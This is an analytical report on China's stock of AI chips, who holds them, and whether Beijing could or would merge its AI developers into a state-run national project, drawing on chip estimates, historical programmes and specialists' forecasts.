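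The 2.8 million H100e are 14% of the world's total of about 20 million. The research group Epoch AI gives lower shares because it counts different things. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. That figure comes mostly from sales revenue and analysts' estimates, and leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production instead. By that method, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

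These shares are fairly consistent. Epoch's 5% is about 1 million H100e. Adding the 660,000 that Epoch estimates were smuggled and Zakaria's 200,000 from the smaller Chinese chipmakers gives about 1.9 million, or nearly 10%. Including the roughly 1 million abroad raises the share to between 14% and 15%.

The Chinese government's total is similar too. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly an H100's speed at the 16-bit precision the government uses, so this is about 1.6 million H100e. Zakaria's figure for chips inside China is 1.8 million. But officials may leave out smuggled chips and include old ones of little use for AI.

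*AI 2027* puts China's computing power at 3 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, or 12% of the world total. That now looks like a good guess for the compute Chinese companies can use. But more than a third of that compute is in other countries, where Beijing can't physically collect the chips.

### Who holds it

Nobody has published a full breakdown of China's computing power by owner. Epoch groups all Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips together, and estimates for individual companies mostly have to start from press reports of their spending.

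ByteDance is probably the largest private holder of computing power in China. It had built up a stockpile of chips worth about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) before the United States barred exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, according to Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. China's H20 imports cost almost $18 billion and provided about 220,000 H100 equivalents. At the same price, ByteDance's stockpile would provide about 170,000. That would be three-quarters of all the H20s sold in China, which seems too many, so the stockpile probably included other chips or undelivered orders.

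The state telecoms operators publish totals in EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). China Mobile reported 92.5 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, and China Unicom reported 45. China Telecom had 91, according to Longport, but its total includes computing power it can "access" as well as what it owns. The three totals add up to about 230,000 H100e if all are measured at 16-bit precision, as China Mobile's is.

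Figures for local governments are harder to use because they cover all the computing power in a place, whoever owns it. China Daily (2026) reports that Guizhou province had more than 150 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2024. But private companies and telecoms operators own some of the data centres there, so adding the province's figure to their totals would count some chips twice.

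Start-ups own much less computing power and rent much of what they use. DeepSeek's early stock of 10,000 A100s was equivalent to only about 3,000 H100s, though the company has since raised a great deal of money.

The three largest holders of computing power in China are probably ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. If Alibaba and Tencent each had as much as ByteDance's estimated 170,000 H100e, the state would have 510,000 H100e by combining all three. This assumption is generous, because the total exceeds all the foreign chips that Zakaria thinks China bought legally. By comparison, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

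| Imaginary pool, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of the compute inside China | Size relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three state telecoms operators | 230,000 | 13% | 13% |
| Three largest platforms | 510,000 | 28% | 29% |
| Every AI chip in China | 1.8 million | 100% | 104% |

Epoch's 90% range for OpenAI runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, so the last row is close to a tie. If Beijing had seized every AI chip in the country, it would have had about as much compute as one American laboratory and much less than Google, which owned about 5 million H100e. Pooling would still give China a far larger project than any it has now, but it would not remove the American advantage.

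### Why the pool would be worth less than its parts

These totals assume that pooled chips deliver the sum of their individual computing power. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step and exchange results before starting the next, so the slow ones hold up the fast ones.

China's stock of AI chips is unusually mixed. Buyers there received about 4 million AI processors in 2025, 55% from Nvidia and 41% from Chinese makers, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Suppose 10,000 H100s were combined with 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, each about a third as fast. If every chip got the same amount of work, the whole group would run at the Huawei chips' pace and deliver the equivalent of about 6,700 H100s, less than the H100s would deliver alone. Engineers could recover much of the loss by giving the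 faster chips more work, reaching up to about 13,400, but they would have to do this again for every new combination of chips. The H20 would add little to training either way, since it is much better suited to running finished models.

Training across several sites also loses efficiency because the sites have to exchange updates. If a model has a trillion parameters and each update takes two bytes, a full exchange between two sites is 2 trillion bytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link carrying a trillion bits a second. The chips might finish computing the step in less time than that. Developers can exchange updates less often or compress them, though this somewhat degrades the result. China has built a test network linking 40 cities, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that it reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That is plausible for jobs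 that exchange little data, but it would be very surprising for training a frontier model, and a vendor's blog isn't enough to establish it.

Much of the software is also tied to Nvidia. Its CUDA tools may be a bigger barrier than the chips, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, practitioners told Asia Society's observers that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that adapting models to Chinese chips took engineers a lot of time. DeepSeek's failed training run was one example of the difficulty. AI coding tools should reduce this work, but a merger would require a lot of it at once.

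Electricity is a smaller problem in China than in America. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100e and draws 170 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that rate, all the AI chips in China would together need about 3.8 gigawatts, or 33 billion kilowatt-hours a year. China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to China Information News (2026), so the chips would use about 0.3% of that. Getting enough power to one place would take time. A zone with 40% of the chips would need 1.5 gigawatts, nine times what Horinger's computers draw, and Horinger took almost three years to go from land clearing to its present size.

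Taking the chips would also disrupt the services that run on them. ByteDance uses AI for search, advertising and recommendations as well as its chatbot. The direct loss from switching off paid AI services might be bearable, since Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Losing advertising revenue would hurt much more. Beijing could take only the chips that companies use for research, which would leave most services running but make the pool much smaller. At OpenAI, research and training took up about half of the compute in 2025. If the three platforms divided theirs in the same way, Beijing would get 255,000 of their 510,000 H100e.

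### The national network and the idle data centres

The state has been trying to coordinate computing power since well before the current AI race. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme encourages companies to build data centres in inland provinces, where land and energy are cheap, and to send computing work there from the coast. A related project, the China Computing Net, is supposed to combine capacity across provinces so that less of it sits unused. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, describe it as central orchestration, but they also list uneven facilities and incompatible hardware among the industry's weaknesses.

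The programme has produced many data centres. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) records 633 large and very large data centres by 2023, a year after the programme began. Officials counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025.

China has had weaker results in dispatching computing work to its data centres. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025) reported in November that use of AI data centres varied widely, and that those led by local governments or state investors had particular room for improvement. Chinese press reports earlier that year put the unused share of newly built capacity as high as 80%, though nobody has audited that figure. In an official newspaper, 郑行昱 and 牟雯波 praise the hub around Hohhot, which includes Horinger, but admit that it still needs breakthroughs in utilization and in sending work between regions.

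The academy says that training a large base model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while smaller centres are good enough for adapting or running models. A national project could use idle chips without disrupting other work, but many of the uses would be limited by the size of each centre. For example, a hundred half-empty centres with 500 chips each would have 50,000 chips in total, but none would be large enough for a frontier training run.

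Local governments have also tried to create demand. Many cities issue compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for renting computing power. In late 2024, Shenzhen promised up to 500 million yuan in vouchers a year. ByteDance spent 170 times that amount on Nvidia chips in 2025. Vouchers can help small companies and fill underused data centres, but they are a weak form of state allocation because the companies decide what to compute.

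The 15th Five-Year Plan goes further, with state-backed scheduling platforms for its national computing network. Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina collection, also finds provisions on government purchases of computing services, on compute leasing and on "exploring" very large AI clusters. A very large cluster would be the most useful of these for a merged project, but "explore" is one of the weaker verbs in a Chinese plan. Kendra Schaefer argues in the same collection that the state can do little more to speed up chip research, so it is concentrating on wasting less of the hardware China already has. None of the provisions they describe would take chips from their owners. A scheduling platform matches computing jobs with machines that owners have chosen to offer.

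### Instructions about Nvidia chips

Officials have been much more forceful about what companies buy. Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Beijing later limited the more powerful H200 too, and in spring 2026 Zakaria left H200 orders out of his count because their regulatory status was unresolved.

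Companies seem to have obeyed Beijing on chip imports. ByteDance planned to spend 100 billion yuan on H200s in 2026, after 85 billion on Nvidia chips in 2025, but the purchase depended on Beijing's approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI* (2025). The plan shows that ByteDance still wanted American chips after months of official discouragement and expected to need permission to buy them.

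It's harder to tell whether the instructions changed what companies use. Nvidia's share of shipments fell to 55% in 2025, from the 95% it says it once had, and Huawei overtook it that year as the main source of new AI compute in China. But Washington's ban on the H20 caused part of that fall, and most of Beijing's instructions came too late in the year to affect the annual figures much. Companies also had ways to keep using Nvidia chips without importing them officially.

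### Smuggling and renting abroad

Smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute inside China, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Isabel Juniewicz, who made it, used American indictments and press investigations to count chips leaving legal supply chains, and reports on Chinese dealers to count those on sale. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which she allows to be anywhere between 10% and 80%.

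Beijing may have tolerated this black market because it found the trade useful, so the market's size doesn't necessarily show that Beijing has lost control of its chip supply. The smugglers are breaking American law, but selling these chips inside China isn't illegal. Some smugglers may also be declaring their shipments to Chinese customs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the gap comes from smuggling, as Epoch suspects, the servers were missing from Malaysia's export records but were declared when they entered China.

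The chips are harder to trace once they are in the country. Reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and one dealer said his customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A list of the large data centres would leave out many of those buyers.

Renting abroad is better evidence of limited control. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models in South-East Asia while Beijing was pressing companies to use Chinese chips at home. Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent this way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million, which is more than three times Zakaria's estimate of all Chinese compute. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented capacity for large-scale training, because long distances cause delays. A reader objected that distance matters little when the whole run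 takes place at the foreign site, and that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right, since Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train at sites abroad.

Beijing could order ByteDance to use its rented machines for a national project, but their foreign owners could switch them off, possibly at Washington's request.

### New chips and installed ones

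The state has shown the most control over what crosses the border, and it should have nearly as much over chips leaving domestic factories. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, and officials who wanted them in one place would have to persuade only that company, which also owns the chips at Horinger.

Directing new chips to the zone takes time, however. In *AI 2027*, the zone reaches its 40% share only once the national stock has doubled. China's official total rose from 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 1,882 by the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The growth rate is uncertain because the two figures come from different agencies. The total will double in about a year, as in the scenario, if it keeps rising by 18% a quarter, or in 19 months if it rises by the same absolute amount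 each quarter.

Chinese factories alone couldn't sustain the faster rate for long. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. To fill the zone quickly, Beijing would therefore have to let in more American chips, which conflicts with its policy of replacing them.

Installed chips would be quicker to pool, but the state would have to take them from their owners. Moving chips between companies is physically possible, since Tencent and Alibaba bought many of their chips from ByteDance's stockpile after the H20 ban. ByteDance chose to sell those chips, however, and there is no public case of officials moving chips from one developer to another against the owner's wishes.

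Beijing would have the least trouble pooling the chips of the telecoms operators, which the state already owns. If the operators' 230,000 H100e were in one place and worked as well as H100s, a 100-day run at 40% of capacity would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times the compute threshold in the October export draft. The real figure would be far lower because the chips are mixed and scattered. But Beijing could start a serious national project this way without asking any private company for its hardware, as long as it could find the researchers.

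### What a miscount could hide

Uncertainty about China's chips also leaves room for a large secret project. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Zakaria's range for the national total spans 3 million H100e. A secret project with 100,000 H100e would be larger than Horinger is now, but it would equal only about 3% of that span, so no outside estimate of the national total would reveal it.

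Satellite images would help monitor a single large site. Epoch tracks Horinger by looking for cooling towers, moving fans and parked cars. A cluster of 100,000 H100e on similar hardware would need about 210 megawatts. Splitting it across ten 21-megawatt sites would attract less attention but make it less useful for one large run. Images can show that a data centre is running, but not whose model it is training.

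Beijing can see customs records, electricity bills and its own companies' reports, so it certainly knows more than foreign analysts do, but it may not know enough for *Plan A*. *Plan A* expects 98.5% of the 1.8 million H100e inside China to be found, which would mean missing no more than 27,000. The estimated range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million.

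## What history and specialists suggest about centralization

Counting chips can show how large a national AI project might be, but not whether China's leaders would start one or how well they would run it. The evidence on those questions is indirect and comes from what the party-state did when it badly wanted other technologies and from what specialists in Chinese politics expect it to do about AI.

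### The bomb and the satellite

China's leaders decided in January 1955 to build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped at first, but in 1959 it refused to hand over a promised sample bomb, and the following year it withdrew its experts. In late 1962 the Party created a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to coordinate the ministries involved. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970. The effort became known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite".

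More than 900 factories, institutes and universities contributed to China's atomic bomb, by the official count. The state kept the work so secret that some researchers couldn't talk publicly about it until decades later, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Mao's "Third Front" programme moved defence industries to the remote west, where the state built secret cities.

China's atomic bomb programme is the strongest precedent for a merger like the one in *AI 2027*. A poor country with very few trained physicists put them to work on one goal and reached it. But the programme had advantages that an AI project would lack. The state already employed nearly all the experts, so it didn't have to take them from competing companies. The experts knew from the American and Soviet tests that a bomb was possible, and a test explosion would show clearly whether they had succeeded. Even so,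 almost ten years passed between the decision to build a bomb and the first test.

The state also failed to protect people it depended on. In 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in rocket materials. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had led much of the early satellite work, killed himself the same year after persecution. China still launched its first satellite in 1970, so the programme survived this treatment of its staff. A modern AI laboratory might not, because many of its researchers could find work abroad if they left in time.

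Famous successes are also a biased sample. China cancelled its first crewed spaceflight programme in the 1970s, and its large airliner, the Y-10, flew in 1980 but never entered service. The Two Bombs, One Satellite programme shows that the party-state can concentrate scarce experts on a technology and succeed, but not how often such attempts work.

### Two ways of making chips

China's long effort to make its own advanced chips is a closer comparison in time and technology. The state's Big Fund has raised almost 690 billion yuan for semiconductors in three phases since 2014, with mixed results. Chinese factories can now make fairly advanced chips, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes their best-known success, a 7-nanometre chip, to Dutch machines that China stockpiled before export restrictions took effect. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had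 run the fund or managed its money.

In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the political scientist Victor Shih described how state-directed lending in China ends up funding bogus technology projects. When a chip company applies for a loan, the bank asks the industry ministry whether the technology is real. A panel of officials and experts, who supposedly have no stake in the company, approves or rejects the application, and the bank follows its decision. The bank has little reason to check for itself, since it is following state priorities with other people's money. According to Shih, the authorities eventually arrested dozens of ministry officials who had approved bogus projects in return for a share of the proceeds. He guesses that the state-financed system produces a dozen or more failures for every success, and points out that BYD and the hedge fund behind DeepSeek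 grew mainly on private money.

A separate part of the chip effort looks much more like the nuclear programme. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret project in Shenzhen to copy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. The project is part of a semiconductor strategy under Ding Xuexiang's science commission, and Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes that employ thousands of engineers. Former ASML engineers work there under false names, and some Huawei staff sleep on site during the week. By early 2025 the team had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18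 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

If these accounts are right, the party-state can still run a large secret project that combines a private company with state institutes. That is better evidence for centralization than anything in DeepSeek's or Alibaba's history. But nobody in China had a profitable EUV business to give up, and the participants weren't rivals selling competing machines. Huawei also had its own strong reason to take part, because American sanctions had cut it off from foreign chipmakers.

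The table compares these efforts with frontier AI.

| Feature | Nuclear and satellite programmes | Chip drive | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the goal known? | Yes, others had already done it | Known for the EUV machine, but leading chips keep improving | Known when copying an American model, unclear when going beyond it |
| Who had the experts? | The state | Chinese companies, state institutes and foreign firms | Mostly competing private companies |
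| How soon is failure obvious? | At the first test | Often after years of construction | Within weeks, from tests and users |
| Does it need paying customers? | No | Yes, for factories to survive | Yes for today's companies, less so for a closed project |
| Main foreign bottleneck | Soviet designs and advice | ASML's machines and their parts | Nvidia's chips |

Building frontier AI is most like building the atomic bomb when China is behind. A Chinese team trying to match an American model knows the result is possible and roughly what the finished model should do. If China were trying to lead, it would need to pursue several research directions without knowing which would work, and a single project might choose the wrong one. Rival companies spread that risk but duplicate experiments.

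Corruption might be easier to spot in AI than in chips, because users would notice a useless model long before anyone noticed a useless factory. But local governments reward companies for filing AI models, so companies can still collect public money for models nobody needs.

### Orders that change on the way down

Zhou's commission existed because ordinary ministries would not have coordinated so well on their own. In *Policy making in China*, Lieberthal and Oksenberg (1988) studied how the state made energy decisions, including those about offshore oil and the Three Gorges dam. They found that the system was authoritarian, but no single body below the top leaders could push a large project through. Ministries and provinces bargained over each project and changed it to suit their own interests.

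Brødsgaard credits their study with naming this pattern "fragmented authoritarianism". It arises partly because a ministry and a province have the same rank in the Chinese system, so neither can give the other a binding order. If the industry ministry wanted chips from a data centre that Zhejiang's government had paid for, it would have to offer Zhejiang something or get a more senior leader to intervene. Local officials who built data centres to meet their own targets reshaped a central policy in the same way.

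The energy cases involved large investments in which every agency had money or territory at stake. The pattern may be weaker in military projects, which have a stricter chain of command. It may also be weaker under Xi Jinping. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) points to reforms he pushed through by strengthening coordination at the Party's centre, whereas Deng Xiaoping had let local governments experiment. Shih goes further and says that in the groups Xi chairs, almost everyone else is too junior to argue with him.

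That makes a quick decision more likely but doesn't remove the bargaining afterwards. Patel asked Shih who would give the order if DeepSeek needed every chip Huawei could make, plus land and power. Shih thought Ding Xuexiang might lead, but power supply comes under the NDRC, so Ding would have to share authority with Premier Li Qiang or Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xi could avoid that by giving Ding sweeping powers or creating a new commission. If Beijing announced such a commission, it would be one of the clearer signs that a merger was coming.

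Specialists don't fully agree on who is in charge even now. Shih said in 2025 that Ding ran the office of the party's cybersecurity commission, which Shih expected to handle advanced AI. Sheehan's 2026 map puts that commission under Cai Qi. Sheehan also told the Center for Humane Technology that the most persistent American misconception is that Xi personally dictates AI policy and the direction of AI companies. Most decisions involve details that even senior officials never see. This account describes ordinary times well, but the scenarios are about the one case in which Xi would pay attention to the details.

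### Control when confident, growth when behind

Beijing's general attitude to technology companies has also changed several times. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Singer and Sheehan argue that the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. They divide the record into four periods.

In the first period, from 2017 to early 2020, officials promoted AI and hardly regulated it. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated facial recognition. The economy soon recovered from the first lockdowns, and in this second period officials began cracking down on platform companies. In the third, ChatGPT exposed a technological gap at a time of slow growth and high youth unemployment, and officials loosened their control. Scholars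 held roundtables on the CAC's draft rules for generative AI, and Baidu quietly lobbied to soften them. The fourth period began in early 2025, when DeepSeek's success restored confidence while the economy stayed weak.

This pattern fits *AI 2027* badly. In the scenario, China's leader responds to being behind by taking control, whereas the real leadership responded to being behind after ChatGPT by giving companies more room. If the pattern holds, a takeover would be more likely after a Chinese triumph than after an American one. However, Chinese leaders saw ChatGPT mainly as a commercial and technological shock. If an American model threatened Chinese military networks, their reaction might be closer to that of the 1950s.

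Three completed periods are a small basis for a general rule. Technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, so the earlier periods can't show which matters more. Singer and Sheehan suggest that the easing may also have happened because a chatbot says something forbidden to only one user, which worries censors less than a post that millions can share.

Events since they wrote have been mixed. Officials blocked the sale of Manus and extended travel limits for AI staff, as one would expect of a confident government. But they also proposed an automatic licence for open models, which does not look like a crackdown. Even in the strictest of the earlier periods, officials did not merge technology companies.

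### Three paths for a Chinese Mythos

In July 2026, four people at ChinaTalk wrote three stories about what Beijing would do if a Chinese laboratory built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. The stories use an imaginary model called GLM 6 from Z.ai.

In the first, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of launch, as it has with earlier models. Security researchers then discover what GLM 6 can do. Beijing can't recall the weights, and officials are divided because the model is winning customers worldwide. They let it spread but start testing later models for hacking ability before release.

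The second story is modelled on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos to selected organizations first. Z.ai realizes how dangerous the model is and proposes a plan to the CAC. Ministries and state companies such as State Grid use the model to find flaws in their own systems, while the security ministry looks for flaws it can exploit abroad. Provincial governments and large technology companies get access two months later, and other businesses wait several more months. Nobody wants to take responsibility for a wider release, so the evaluation drags on until the American lead becomes embarrassing.

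In the third, the state keeps the full model for itself. New rules give officials first access to every major update, and when they test GLM 6, they find it exceptional. The CAC summons Z.ai's leaders, who agree to install the full model on government machines and give the public a weakened version. Officials pressure other developers to sign over computing power to Z.ai and sometimes poach their star researchers.

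| Author | Open release | Staged access | Confinement to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The four write for the same newsletter and read much the same news, but their estimates of the odds of confinement range from 10% to 45%. Much of the difference comes from what they compare AI with. Zhang starts from weapons programmes such as Two Bombs, One Satellite. She thinks a state that built secret cities would be tempted to hide a model, which is easier to hide than a mine or a factory when nobody knows how much computing power China has. Schneider and Ottinger start from private companies. Schneider believes Xi learned from the tech crackdown that he can't rely on the state for breakthroughs, and Ottinger thinks the Party may doubt that its involvement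 would improve on what companies have already built.

Zakaria, who gave confinement the lowest odds, put more weight on recent behaviour. Z.ai had released GLM 5.2 and Moonshot had released Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny, and he had seen no sign that officials tested models for cyber or biological dangers. But he noted that developers talk informally with regulators and would probably mention a dangerous model before launching it.

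Schneider's case for staged access seems the strongest argument in the piece. Open release brings China diffuse benefits, such as a better reputation abroad, while the harm would fall on a security apparatus that doesn't want to share hacking tools. Groups with concentrated losses usually fight harder than groups with diffuse gains. But his argument doesn't rule out confinement, because the same apparatus would be happy to keep the model permanently.

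Zhang raises the best objection to her own view, which is that the state would struggle to staff a secret laboratory from scratch because China has few star AI researchers, they know each other, and many have worked abroad. She therefore imagines the CAC partly absorbing Z.ai. This is less than the merger in *AI 2027*, because the other developers survive and continue to build models. The 10–45% is therefore not the probability of a national merger.

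Zhang also says that outsiders wouldn't find out if the path she favours came true, because a model could stay hidden for years behind a weakened public one. An open release would confirm the open-release story within days. Zakaria's evidence from Kimi K3 is therefore weaker evidence against confinement than it appears. Moonshot's release of the K3.1 Pro weights in November slightly supports the open-release story, but it isn't clear that the model matches Mythos.

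### Steering before seizure

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, argues at length that Beijing would avoid nationalization. China has many ways to influence a private laboratory, including procurement, filing rules, partnerships with state companies and informal instructions, so it has less need to seize one. The essay compares this arrangement to an exoskeleton, a frame of state infrastructure and standards built around companies that remain formally independent.

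The argument depends on a "paradox of control" in which Beijing can force a laboratory to cooperate more easily than Washington can, but can't force it to stay at the frontier. Elite engineers want freedom to experiment and access to open research, and a laboratory that lost these engineers could fall behind even with the state's best chips. Chinese policy documents partly support this reading, since they contain a lot about attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms.

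The essay gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- A laboratory becomes indispensable and resists official guidance, for example on military uses.
- A model causes a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack or a political crisis.
- War or another acute crisis breaks out, perhaps over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's computing power.
- An American or allied laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with different incentives.
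- The state loses control over computing power, for instance because laboratories rely on foreign data centres.

Even then, it expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and controlled allocation of chips before formal expropriation. This is plausible, but those steps could together amount to centralization without any change of ownership.

Two of the conditions may already be partly met, given Mythos and the Chinese models reportedly trained in South-East Asia. Beijing responded with consultations, travel limits and a draft export catalogue, which supports the prediction that it would steer first. The conditions are also vague. The essay refers to the use of foreign computing "in ways Beijing viewed as strategically unacceptable", but outsiders can only learn what Beijing finds unacceptable by watching how it reacts.

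Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, thinks companies have much less independence than this account implies. She argues that Chinese founders have learned from the cases of Jack Ma and Manus to leave the largest questions to the state, and that no courts, unions or campaign groups could help them resist. If she is right, the order to merge would meet little open opposition. But researchers may still be unproductive even if founders comply, and the paradox of control is more about productivity than disobedience.

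### Does Beijing want general AI?

All of this assumes that China's leaders care enough about artificial general intelligence (AGI) to accept the drawbacks of a merger. Specialists disagree about that as well. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, argues that the leaders do. He starts with the national AI plan of 2017, which listed general AI among its research topics, and Xi's 2018 call for breakthroughs at the frontier of AI. In 2020, the city of Beijing and national ministries backed an institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city announced plans to pool computing power across several clouds and explore new paths to AGI. Johnson ends with the "AI+" plan of August 2025.

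Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, interprets much of the same record the opposite way. The 2017 plan mentions AGI once in passing, and the AI+ plan doesn't mention it directly. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, as opposed to a system built for one task. Chan sees officials treating AI as something like electricity or the internet, where a country gets ahead by using the technology well. The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, by contrast, do talk about AGI.

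Chan's reading of AI+ is more convincing than Johnson's. The passages Johnson quotes from the plan concern AI agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy", and his conclusion that the plan made "applied AGI" a national benchmark is an interpretation. But Chan's point about translation is weaker. He cites a 2023 article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, to show that officials meant general-purpose AI, yet the article also calls this "strong AI" and says it can generalize as people do, which is fairly close to what Americans mean by AGI.

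Chinese research papers show that interest in AGI is real in at least part of the system. *China’s Cognitive AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined Chinese publications from 2018 to 2022. Most concerned routine applications, but it found enough work on possible precursors of AGI to conclude that China's claims to be pursuing it were genuine. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes the city's efforts to develop general AI by exposing systems to real-world problems, so deploying AI and pursuing AGI may be less separate than the debate suggests. Some of the elite are sceptical, however. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes the CAC's chief engineer calling large models overhyped.

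Chan suggests three signs that would indicate Beijing had begun a race to AGI: importing as many Nvidia chips as possible, taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba to centralize computing power, and turning against open models. By December 2026 officials were still restricting chip imports and were not known to have taken over any data centres. The export draft protected open release, though Alibaba kept its new flagship model closed. A secret project might show none of these signs, but one large enough to need most of the country's chips could hardly avoid taking over data centres.

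Johnson's account wouldn't make a merger likely even if he were right about the goal. In the system he describes, the state builds computing centres and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. Leaders who badly wanted AGI could still think competing companies were the quickest way to get it.

### Forecasts on nationalization

There seems to be no published survey asking China specialists how likely a merger of the country's AI developers is. The nearest thing is *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?*, a tiny market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. In December 2025 it gave a 40% chance that top Party leaders would clearly embrace AGI before 2027. The market required at least three of five kinds of evidence. Merging or effectively nationalizing a leading laboratory was one way to supply one of them, but it was neither necessary nor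 sufficient.

More people have made forecasts about the United States, and the results depend heavily on the question. In June 2026, Manifold's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* (2023) stood at 65%, with 39 forecasters. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts put the chance of one kind of government-led project at 34%. A project counted only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and acquired the first AI system that sped up AI research tenfold. That definition would suit China well because it depends on who controls the work rather than who owns the company.

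Small groups can still help show which arguments matter, as ChinaTalk's four authors do. Their odds are less informative because the average depends so much on who is included. Their average for confinement is 22.5%, but it falls to 15% without Zhang and rises to about 27% without Zakaria. A better forecast would need a larger group and an event that outsiders could check, such as two of the seven main developers putting their researchers under one management by the end of 2028. Nobody appears to have put that question to a large group of people who know China well.
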